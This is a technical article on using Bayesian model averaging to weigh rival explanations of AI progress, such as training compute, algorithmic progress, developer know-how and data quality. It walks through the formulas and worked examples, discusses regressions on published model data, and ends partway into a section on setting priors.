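# Bayesian model averaging over candidate predictors in AI forecasting

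## What it means to average over models

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for making forecasts when several equations describe the same data about equally well. The analyst weights each equation according to how plausible it looked beforehand and how well it predicted the data, then takes the weighted average of their forecasts. Growth economists adopted the method around 2001 to weigh rival explanations of why some countries grow faster than others. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. AI systems have improved quickly, and several possible causes of the improvement have grown at the same time. Forecasts for the next few years depend a good deal on which of these causes were responsible.

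### Two forecasters and one past

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. The research organisation Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024 among systems that ranked in the top ten for training compute at their release. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation might spread through the economy, cites a 2024 estimate that this requirement halves roughly every eight months for language systems. Another way to measure algorithmic progress, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to track how far capability rises at a constant compute budget. A time horizon measures capability as the length of task, in the time skilled humans need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success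 rate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by relating task duration to AI agents' success rates.

Suppose a capability index has risen by 10 points a year while training compute grew 5.3-fold a year. One forecaster credits compute and uses an equation in which every tenfold increase in compute adds about 13.8 points. Another credits algorithms, thinks that new ideas arrive at a steady pace and soon reach everyone, and uses an equation in which the index gains 10 points a year regardless of compute. Both equations fit the past data exactly. If compute growth then slows to a doubling each year, the compute forecaster expects 4.2 points a year, while the algorithms forecaster still expects 10.

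Real data can be similarly ambiguous. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon data, fits four shapes of growth curve and finds that they match the data equally well but give different forecasts. The 95% interval for the date when time horizons reach 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with a linear trend and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one.

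Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Analysts usually estimate it as the rise in capability that compute doesn't explain, much as economists treat the part of output growth that capital and labour don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability levels off some time after compute stops growing. A forecaster who believes this cannot cleanly attribute progress to either compute or algorithms.

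### Predictors, models and the candidate set

Some vocabulary is necessary before the formulas. A predictor is a measured variable that may help explain the outcome, such as training compute or release date. A model is a statistical equation that predicts the outcome from a chosen set of predictors. (The word never refers here to an AI system.) In the usual linear case a model has the form

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 x_{1i} + \beta_2 x_{2i} + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

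where $y_i$ is the outcome for AI system $i$, the $x$'s are the values of the predictors for that system, $\alpha$ is a constant, each $\beta$ is a coefficient that says how far the outcome moves with its predictor, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Leaving a predictor out is the same as setting its coefficient to zero.

The candidate set contains all the models being averaged. With two predictors, compute and release date, there are four models: neither predictor, compute alone, release date alone, and both. Each additional predictor can be included or left out, which doubles the count, so $K$ predictors give $2^K$ models. Five predictors give 32 models, and 41 give about 2.2 trillion.

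Model averaging includes every combination of predictors, even when the debate is between compute and algorithms, because one theory can be true without the other being false. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, cites the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who call growth theories "open-ended" in this sense. For example, trade policy could affect growth whether or not inequality does. The same holds for the drivers of AI progress.

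Models in a candidate set can differ in more than their predictors, and even a small set can be revealing. Steel describes a study of capital punishment that combined four modelling choices, including the form of the regression and whether to allow for unexplained differences between US states, to produce only 20 models. Their estimates of net lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, so an analyst who reported only one model could have claimed a strong result in either direction. A model left out of the set contributes nothing to the average, however good it is. In practice, the set is likely to be open, meaning that none of its models is the process that generated the data.

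### The formulas

Write $D$ for the observed data and $M_j$ for model number $j$. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the model after seeing the data:

$$P(M_j \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{2^K} p(D \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}$$

$P(M_j)$ is the prior probability, the weight the analyst gives the model before seeing the data. $p(D \mid M_j)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model. The denominator sums the product of these two over all the models, so the posterior probabilities on the left sum to one. For any two models, the ratio of posterior probabilities equals the ratio of marginal likelihoods (the Bayes factor) times the ratio of priors.

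The marginal likelihood takes some care, because a model does not assign a probability to the data until its coefficients have values. The analyst therefore averages over them:

$$p(D \mid M_j) = \int p(D \mid \theta_j, M_j)\,p(\theta_j \mid M_j)\,d\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ stands for the unknown quantities in model $j$ (its constant, its coefficients and the size of its errors), and $p(\theta_j \mid M_j)$ is their prior. The score therefore measures how well the model predicted on average across all the values its prior allowed, with each value weighted by its prior probability. Adding a predictor never worsens the best fit a model can achieve, but it spreads the model's probability over more possibilities, which can lower the score. The size of this penalty depends on the prior.

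A common approximation shows the trade. Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, let the data dominate the prior for the coefficients and arrive at

$$P(M_j \mid D) \propto P(M_j)\; n^{-k_j/2}\; \mathrm{SSE}_j^{-n/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $k_j$ the number of predictors in the model, and $\mathrm{SSE}_j$ the sum of its squared errors. The middle factor punishes size and the last one rewards fit. With equal priors and 88 observations, one more predictor has to cut the squared error by about 5% just to keep the model's weight where it was. With 30 observations it has to cut it by about 11%.

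Now the forecast. If $\tilde y$ is the future value of interest, its distribution under BMA is

$$p(\tilde y \mid D) = \sum_{j} P(M_j \mid D)\; p(\tilde y \mid D, M_j)$$

that is, each model's own forecast distribution times that model's posterior probability, added up. Anything that means the same in every model will do in place of $\tilde y$. A forecast of the index passes this test easily. A coefficient may not, since the effect of compute with release date held fixed is a different quantity from the effect of compute alone, and Stata's *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging* tells users to be careful when they average coefficients.

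Suppose the data in the invented case contain some noise, so the fits differ slightly, and the four models start with equal prior probabilities. The marginal likelihoods of the models with compute alone, release date alone and both predictors are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1. The model with no predictors has a marginal likelihood so low that we can ignore it.

| Predictors in the model | Posterior probability | Forecast gain next year, in points |
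|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.500 | 4.2 |
| Release date | 0.375 | 10.0 |
| Compute and release date | 0.125 | 7.0 |

The averaged forecast is 6.7 points, but that figure is not especially likely under either of the two leading models. This is a good reason to publish the whole two-peaked distribution along with the mean.

### Uncertainty within models and between them

The variance of the averaged forecast splits in two:

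$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid D) = \sum_j P(M_j \mid D)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid D, M_j) + \sum_j P(M_j \mid D)\,\bigl(E(\tilde y \mid D, M_j) - E(\tilde y \mid D)\bigr)^2$$

$E$ denotes a mean. $E(\tilde y \mid D, M_j)$ is the central forecast of model $j$, and $E(\tilde y \mid D)$ is the average over all models. The first sum is the uncertainty within models, which reflects the spread of each model's own forecast. The second is the uncertainty between models, which grows as their central forecasts differ more.

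Suppose each model in the table has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variance within models is then 2.25 and the variance between them is about 7.2, for a total of roughly 9.5 and a standard deviation of 3.1. About three quarters of the total variance comes from not knowing which model to use.

An analyst who selects the most probable model gives it a weight of one and all the others zero. The average forecast is then that model's forecast, so the squared difference is zero and the second sum disappears. The resulting forecast is 4.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A gain of 10 points, the release-date model's central forecast, now looks almost impossible because it is nearly four standard deviations away, though nothing in the data justified this change. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warned in *Bayesian model averaging*, a widely used tutorial, that selecting a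 single model leads to over-confident inferences and decisions that are riskier than the people making them realise.

The practical gain from averaging is less clear than the algebra might suggest. In a comment on the tutorial, the statistician David Draper revisited its example of patients with liver disease. Among those whom BMA had put in the high-risk group, 81% died, against 75% for a standard method of choosing predictors step by step and 72% for the single most probable model. The standard errors were five or six points, and Draper called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". In a second example, on body fat, with 251 people and 13 predictors, Draper used every predictor at once. The resulting 90% intervals covered 86% of new cases, which was better than the selection methods but not better than BMA. With ten times as much simulated data, coverage was 89%, almost exactly the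 intended 90%. Draper guessed that averaging helps most when there are few observations relative to the number of predictors. AI forecasters are in that position, since they often have only a few dozen leading AI systems to work with.

### What an inclusion probability measures

BMA also yields a figure for each predictor. The posterior inclusion probability of predictor $k$ is the summed posterior probability of all the models that contain it:

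$$\mathrm{PIP}_k = \sum_{j\,:\,x_k \in M_j} P(M_j \mid D)$$

In the invented case, the inclusion probability is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 for compute and 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 for release date. Neither number is high, even though every model with appreciable weight contains at least one of the two predictors. Compute and release date rose together, so either can substitute for the other, and the probability is split between models that use one and models that use the other. Two such predictors can both have low inclusion probabilities even when it is nearly certain that at least one of them belongs in the equation.

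An inclusion probability means little until it is compared with the prior inclusion probability, which is its value before the data are considered. When all combinations start out equally likely, that prior is 0.5, so we learn nothing about release date and little about compute from the invented data. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues expected about seven of their 67 variables to matter, so each variable's prior was 7/67, or 0.104. The data raised the probability above that prior for 18 variables. Stata describes another convention, which treats a predictor as important if its inclusion probability is above 0.5, and only five of the 67 variables meet it.

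A predictor with a lower inclusion probability can have a larger estimated effect in the models that include it. In the same growth data, the price of investment goods has an inclusion probability of 0.774, and an indicator for sub-Saharan African countries has 0.154. Yet in the models that include them, a difference of one standard deviation in the investment price is associated with a difference of about 0.45 percentage points in annual growth, compared with about 0.68 for the African indicator. The coefficient used in a forecast is the average coefficient in the models that include the predictor, multiplied by its inclusion probability.

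A high inclusion probability also does not establish that a variable is a cause. The top variable in the growth ranking, at 0.823, is an indicator for being in East Asia. It predicts growth because East Asian economies grew exceptionally fast between 1960 and the mid-1990s, for reasons that the other 66 variables do not fully capture. Similarly, release date can predict very well in AI data because it is correlated with everything that improved over time.

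To estimate causal effects with model averaging, epidemiologists have had to add requirements for the models. *A causal exposure response function with local adjustment for confounding* (2018), a study of air pollution and health, interprets the pollution coefficient as causal only where the model also includes enough of the variables that could distort the comparison. *Model Averaging for Improving Inference from Causal Diagrams* restricts the candidate set to models that fit a causal diagram drawn before the analysis. This helps avoid adjusting for an intermediate step between cause and effect. For instance, more compute lets a developer train a larger network. If network size and compute are both candidate predictors, size may receive most of the weight and compute may look unnecessary, even though it made the larger network possible.

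### From Leamer to growth economics

Stata traces Bayesian model averaging to work in the 1960s, including Harry Roberts's 1965 proposal to combine two models. The economist Edward Leamer generalised that proposal in a 1978 book on how researchers search for specifications. Before computers made the method practical, few people could use it, because the integrals were hard and the sums enormous. In the 1990s Adrian Raftery, David Madigan and their co-authors introduced methods that sample mostly from the more probable models. *Bayesian model averaging for linear regression models* (Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting, 1997) set out the average over all combinations of predictors.

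BMA was well suited to growth economics, where theorists had proposed more explanatory variables than there are countries, so no regression could include them all. An earlier robustness test required a variable to keep its sign whatever other variables were in the equation. Almost none passed, because a single regression could disqualify a variable, even if that regression fit the data poorly. Carmen Fernández, Eduardo Ley and Mark Steel applied BMA in 2001 to 72 countries and 41 possible predictors. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues followed in 2004 with 88 countries and 67 variables, and estimated a sample of about 89 million of the roughly 1.48 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible models.

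The closest parallel to the AI dispute is the debate over geography, trade and institutions as explanations of economic development. Influential papers had each considered a narrow range of models. Two concluded that institutions were the only robust driver, and another that trade dominated. According to Steel, later analyses with BMA found all three important. This does not settle what causes growth, but it suggests that some of the disagreement came from which models each team had left out.

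### Has anyone done this for AI?

As of early December 2026, no published AI forecast seems to have used Bayesian model averaging over a set of candidate predictors and reported their inclusion probabilities. Candidate predictors are available, since METR's time-horizon paper reviews earlier work that relates benchmark scores to release date, compute and other inputs. The method is also fairly routine in other fields. *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (2025), which projects how many pupils will reach minimum proficiency in reading and mathematics, applies it to 31 predictors with off-the-shelf software.

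The closest work in AI forecasting is probably Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fits eight curves to each of four capability measures and compares how well they predict later data. But the curves are functions of time, though one has separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, and Epoch AI ranks them without averaging. METR (2026) discusses how modelling choices affect its time horizon estimates. It lists Bayesian models among the options it has not yet explored thoroughly, and thinks they are relatively unlikely to move the results outside the existing confidence intervals.

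The one explicit proposal is in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts and suggests using BMA to combine several models of AI risk. The paper cites weather forecasting, where BMA has given narrower prediction intervals than the raw collection of forecasts. The risk models it would combine trace chains of events from a hazard to the damage it does, and are not meant to explain why capabilities grow.

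## Turning theories of AI progress into candidate predictors

To apply BMA to AI progress, a forecaster first has to represent each theory with a variable that has a known value for every AI system in the data. BMA weighs only these variables, so a true theory can get a low inclusion probability if its variable represents it poorly.

### Six theories and their stand-ins

| Theory | Source of progress | Possible predictor | If compute growth slows |
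|---|---|---|---|
| Compute scaling | More computation in training | Logarithm of training compute | Progress slows roughly in proportion |
| Shared algorithmic progress | Methods that soon spread to every developer | Release date, or an indicator for each period | Progress continues at the old pace, unless the methods need scale |
| Developer know-how | Techniques that a developer keeps to itself | An indicator for each developer | Gaps between developers persist, but a fixed advantage adds no growth |
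| Post-training and inference compute | Further training after the initial run, and longer reasoning before each answer | Post-training compute, length of reasoning, or an indicator for reasoning systems | Progress continues if developers can move compute to these uses |
| Data quality | Better filtered, expert-written or AI-generated training data | Spending on data, or a quality score for the training data | Progress continues until good data runs short |
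| Research labour with AI feedback | More research effort, some of it from AI systems | Research staff, experimental compute, AI use in research | Progress slows less if labour can replace experiments |

Compute scaling looks like the simplest theory, but developers use compute both to train larger AI systems and to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, allow for both and arrive at

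$$\text{growth of time horizon} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times \text{growth of research and training compute}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with algorithms held fixed, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more experimental compute. Halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

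Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.45 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, so nearly half of compute's total effect comes through algorithms. If a regression includes both compute and release date, the coefficient on compute mostly reflects the direct effect, and the time trend absorbs the effect through algorithms. The fitted model then projects that algorithmic progress will continue at the same rate after compute growth slows, which contradicts the theory the model was supposed to represent.

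The equation also assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human staff as a separate input, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The usual proxy for shared algorithmic progress is release date, which reflects everything that changed over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists five such changes: changes to the core learning method, ways to handle longer inputs, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes that no efficiency measure captures well, such as reasoning. Some of these have a ceiling. Hardware tuning, for instance, cannot push a chip above 100% utilisation, so a trend that includes early gains from tuning may not last.

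The measured rate also depends on which AI systems the analyst follows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the systems that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute required falls between 16-fold and 60-fold per year. But this is the rate of catching up to a level that others may already have reached. Developers who are catching up can sometimes train on the outputs of a stronger system, which a developer at the frontier cannot do.

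Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that post-training accounts for a growing part of recent improvement, but it is harder to represent as a predictor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites an estimate that early reasoning systems gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, but finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. A forecaster may therefore have to settle for an indicator that is one for reasoning systems and zero for the rest. In the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every system that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning system, so at the frontier this indicator is almost the same variable as "released after October 2024".

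Data quality has some experimental support as a candidate predictor. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea by training small AI systems on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. However, Patel and Han trained with at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large systems, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. Few estimates exist even of what developers of commercial AI systems spend on data.

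Data on research labour are the most limited. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but headcount includes many people who do no research. There are no public figures for how much developers spend running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI has disclosed only that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months.

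Two statistical problems would remain even with perfect records. First, all the AI systems a developer releases in one year share the same staff figure, so a dataset of hundreds of systems may contain only a few dozen distinct values. Second, if AI systems speed up research, capability is both a cause and a result of AI use. Using last year's value of the predictor reduces the second problem but does not remove it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that shortages of training data could slow this feedback without stopping it, so the theories about data and labour may not be separable either.

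### A regression on 809 AI systems

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put three of the six theories into one regression. They assembled 809 language systems released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

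$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_{t(i)} + \nu_{j(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score $y_i$, corrected for random guessing. Training compute $c_i$ is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). The term $\delta_{t(i)}$ represents shared algorithmic progress as an effect for each of three release periods of about equal length. The term $\nu_{j(i)}$ is an effect for the developer: ten named companies or system families, plus three groups of other developers sorted by size. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers whatever is specific to a single AI system.

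A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing another effect by this slope converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

$$M = 10^{\,\delta_t/\beta_c} = 10^{\,0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

An AI system from the last period therefore did as well as a first-period system that used 7.5 times as much compute. But the effect for the middle period is 0.702, practically the same as for the last, so nearly all the measured shared progress came between the first period and the second. A straight line in release date would turn this single step into a steady yearly gain and project it forward. Mertens and colleagues found similar shares of explained variation when they used quarterly effects or a curved time trend, but models that explain similar shares can still give different forecasts.

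The developer effects are large, with DeepSeek using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Developer know-how here includes high-quality datasets and stronger systems used as teachers, so these effects overlap with the data theory. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi systems as an example of what synthetic data can do. A measure of data quality, if added to the regression, might explain much of Microsoft's advantage.

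Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to measure each predictor's contribution. It adds the predictors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one raises $R^2$, the share of variation that the regression explains. Across all 809 systems, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14–18% and the release period for only a few per cent, which leaves 47% unexplained. Among the 122 systems from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

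A predictor can explain little of the variation and still almost certainly belong in the equation, so these shares should not be read as inclusion probabilities. If the two period indicators raise $R^2$ from 0.496 to 0.526 when they enter last, the approximation for posterior model probabilities given earlier puts the odds in favour of including them at tens of millions to one, assuming 809 independent observations. The observations are not independent, however, because many entries are adapted versions of the same starting system, and 770 leaderboard entries derive from only 211 base systems. With 211 observations and the same $R^2$ values, the odds fall to about three to one. An analyst applying BMA to this dataset should decide how to count related systems before looking at any inclusion probability.

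### Why compute matters more at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the differences in performance among 809 AI systems to compute, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The figures differ because the second comes from adding up the fitted terms for the single best system, not from comparing systems. The frontier share rose from 77% in the first period to 88% in the last.

A related calculation shows what changed over time by splitting up the rise in log-odds from the best early system, Llama 2 70B, to the best late one, GPT-4.5. A second comparison tracks the smallest system from a major developer that could score at least 15%.

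| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best system, early to late | Smallest system scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the system | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (components are rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold steps, and each step corresponds to 0.79. Shared progress contributed a much smaller factor, 7.5, over the same period. Most of the 809 systems are far from the frontier. They come from many developers with different aims, and among the major developers' systems, those at the 90th percentile turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. This variation in efficiency adds a lot to the differences between systems, but it has no consistent trend over time, so it explains little of the frontier's growth.

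The evidence that compute was the leading driver of frontier progress in this period is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage, mainly because the frontier result applies one slope to every AI system. Among the 61 larger systems from major developers, the slope on compute is only 0.47. At that rate, 3.7 tenfold steps would contribute about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, leaving about 0.8 for other causes. The compute figures for the largest proprietary systems are also outside estimates. When Mertens and colleagues drop the systems that depend on them, DeepSeek V3 becomes the best late system, and compute contributes 1.5 points against 0.7 for shared progress. The main sample also leaves out ten reasoning systems. With those included, frontier progress depends less on scale, though compute is still the largest contributor.

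### When a better algorithm needs more compute

The regression assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies compute by the same factor for small and large AI systems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this is probably wrong for the improvements that mattered most. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithms made training language systems 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

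Their first experiments were ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component of a small AI system at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they accounted for less than 10x. Improvements they did not test, such as better data, contributed less than another 10x according to earlier studies. The total was therefore below 100x, far short of 22,000x.

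They then compared the Transformer, the network design underlying modern language systems, with the LSTM, which it replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A second innovation, a better split of compute between network size and training data, also becomes more valuable with scale and contributes a factor of 3.7. The remaining innovations contribute a factor of 2.6, and multiplying all three factors gives about 3,360.

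On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of this reconstructed gain and about 72% of the original 22,000. The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest system had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the trend has to hold across about five more orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction and still found that these two innovations accounted for most of the gain. The experiments do not cover post-training and rely on other people's estimates for data.

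A little algebra shows why this matters for forecasting. Suppose capability is $a + b\log c$ with an old method and $a' + b'\log c$ with a new one, where $b'$ is larger than $b$. The old method would need more compute to match the new one, by a factor $G$ given by

$$\log G = \frac{a'-a}{b} + \left(\frac{b'}{b}-1\right)\log c$$

$G$ grows with $c$, so the measured efficiency gain keeps rising as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything after the switch. If $b'$ is one and a half times $b$ and compute grows 5.3-fold a year, an analyst would record algorithmic progress of 2.3x a year. If compute growth slowed to 2x a year, the recorded rate would drop to 1.4x. A model that represented algorithms by release date alone would still project 2.3x.

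To represent this theory, a regression needs an interaction, meaning a predictor formed by multiplying two others:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 t + \beta_3\,(x \times t) + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is log compute and $t$ is release date. The value of extra compute is now $\beta_1 + \beta_3 t$, so it can rise over time. If the candidate set contains compute and release date only as separate predictors, $\beta_3$ is zero in every model, and no weighting of those models can produce anything else. Analysts commonly allow the product into a model only when both of its parts are there too, which gives five models for these three terms instead of eight. They should also subtract the averages from $x$ and $t$ before multiplying. Otherwise the product will be almost a copy of release date, because log compute varies little relative to its average.

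Mertens and colleagues tested a version of this interaction and found no statistically significant change in the compute slope. The slope was 0.64 in the first period and 0.13 and 0.16 higher in the next two, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.19 on those differences. These estimates are compatible both with no change and with a slope that nearly doubled. The sample also begins in late 2022, well after developers had moved to Transformers, so it excludes the switch that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important.

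Improvements can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9x for their tested innovations at small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because a model that simply adds the two effects explains 88% of the variance in benchmark scores. But their combined estimate of 1.57x a year compounds to about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x gives 44x. Effects can be additive in benchmark scores without being additive in log compute, so whether a model needs an interaction term depends partly on the outcome it predicts.

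### Why compute and release date are hard to separate

Compute and release date rise together because developers have raised their budgets almost every year. Researchers found better algorithms during the same years, partly by running more experiments on the additional chips. Among frontier systems, log compute is therefore close to a straight line in time. If it were exactly $x = \kappa t$, the two terms in the regression would collapse into one:

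$$\beta_1 x + \beta_2 t = (\beta_1\kappa + \beta_2)\,t$$

The data would then determine the sum in brackets but not how to divide it. In the invented case from the previous section, the sum is 10 points a year and $\kappa$ is 0.72 tenfold steps a year. The whole gain could come from compute, from the calendar, or from a mix such as 7.1 points per tenfold step of compute plus 4.9 points a year. This is why the three models there fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts once compute growth slows.

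Real predictors are never perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation (collinearity) still makes their separate effects hard to estimate. With two predictors whose correlation is $r$, the variance of each estimated coefficient is $1/(1-r^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99.

Correlation among predictors also makes inclusion probabilities less reliable. *Variations of Power-Expected-Posterior Priors in Normal Regression Models* (2016) includes a simulation using predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.9. Even with 500 observations, most of the simulated datasets didn't strongly support the true model. For one predictor with a real effect, the median inclusion probability passed 0.5 only at about 1,000 observations. Predictors with no effect received low probabilities with far fewer observations. So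 with a few dozen AI systems, a low inclusion probability for compute would be weak evidence that compute doesn't matter.

Reporting joint inclusion probabilities helps when predictors are correlated, a practice Steel traces to a 2015 study by Ghosh and Ghattas. In the invented example, compute and release date appear together with probability 0.125, well below the value of about 0.31 that independent inclusion would give, which indicates that they are substitutes.

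Adding several stand-ins for one theory also raises the prior probability that the theory is represented in the model. Suppose the candidate set includes training compute, training cost and number of chips, each with a prior inclusion probability of 0.5. The prior probability that at least one of them is included is then 87.5%, compared with 50% for a theory that has a single stand-in. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) discusses giving near-copies lower prior inclusion probabilities so that together they count roughly as one variable.

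Better data would help more than any adjustment to the method. The forecaster needs AI systems whose compute does not closely track their release date. Small systems are one source, because developers keep releasing them alongside large ones. In the sample that Mertens and colleagues used, systems at the 95th percentile of compute had 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. However, small systems may follow a different pattern, since the compute slope among major developers is 1.10 for the smaller half of systems and 0.47 for the larger half.

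Families of AI systems that share a training recipe but differ in size are another source. Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that a single slope between log compute and log time horizon accounted for about 91% of the variation within families, though the line flattened a little at the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does the same with three generations of Llama, then attributes to algorithms the progress that compute doesn't explain. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the slope from Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall and the slope from Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. Estimating the effect of compute within families avoids the collinearity between compute and algorithmic progress, but the result then depends heavily on which family the analyst relies on.

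### Choosing the outcome

The forecaster also has to decide what the models should predict. The main options are the log-odds of a benchmark score, a combined capability index, and the logarithm of the time horizon. These are more closely related than they appear. The index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from fitting 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks to the equation

$$\text{score}_{ib} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_i - D_b)}}$$

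where $C_i$ is the capability of system $i$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Rearranged, it says that the log-odds of a score equal $\alpha_b(C_i - D_b)$. The log-odds on any one benchmark are thus the same index on a different scale, apart from noise. The logarithm of the time horizon is also roughly linear in the index: a line with a slope of 3.69 gives an $R^2$ of 0.85. If all these relations held exactly, switching outcomes would only change the units of the coefficients.

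Each outcome has weaknesses. Log-odds correct for the limited range of a percentage score, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. But they also magnify small errors near the top of that range, and a single benchmark can reflect what certain developers chose to train for. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of difficult mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the major developers' systems rose from 41x to 186x.

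A combined index is less sensitive to any one benchmark and can track progress after older tests become too easy. The fit uses neither compute nor release date, so the index doesn't presuppose what drives progress. It does assume that one number can describe an AI system. Anthropic's Claude systems scored better than the index predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so the mix of benchmarks could create or hide a developer effect. The index values are also estimates, and treating them as exact would make BMA too confident.

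Time horizons are useful in a forecast because their units are easy to understand. But only about 26 AI systems had both a time horizon and an index value in the *Rosetta Stone* data, and the time-horizon tasks come mostly from software. So few observations are unlikely to be enough to separate six theories, or even to estimate one interaction well.

BMA cannot choose among the three outcomes. Marginal likelihoods are comparable only between models of the same data, so models that predict different outcomes cannot share a candidate set. A forecaster can run the analysis separately for each outcome, ideally on the same AI systems, and compare the inclusion probabilities. If compute has the higher inclusion probability for the index but the developer has the higher one for a single benchmark, the likely reason is that some developers trained for that benchmark.

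## Setting the priors

After choosing the predictors and the outcome, the forecaster must set a prior probability for each candidate model and a prior distribution for the coefficients within each model. Steel warns that both priors can strongly affect the posterior model probabilities, even when they barely change the estimates within any one model. Software usually supplies defaults, so the forecaster can make both choices without noticing.

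### How many predictors to expect

The simplest rule gives each of the $2^K$ models the same probability. This favors a middling number of predictors, even though it looks neutral, because far more models are of middling size than are very small or very large. With six predictors, one for each theory in the previous section, 20 of the 64 models contain exactly three predictors and only one contains none. Equal probabilities therefore imply a fairly firm belief that about half the candidates matter.

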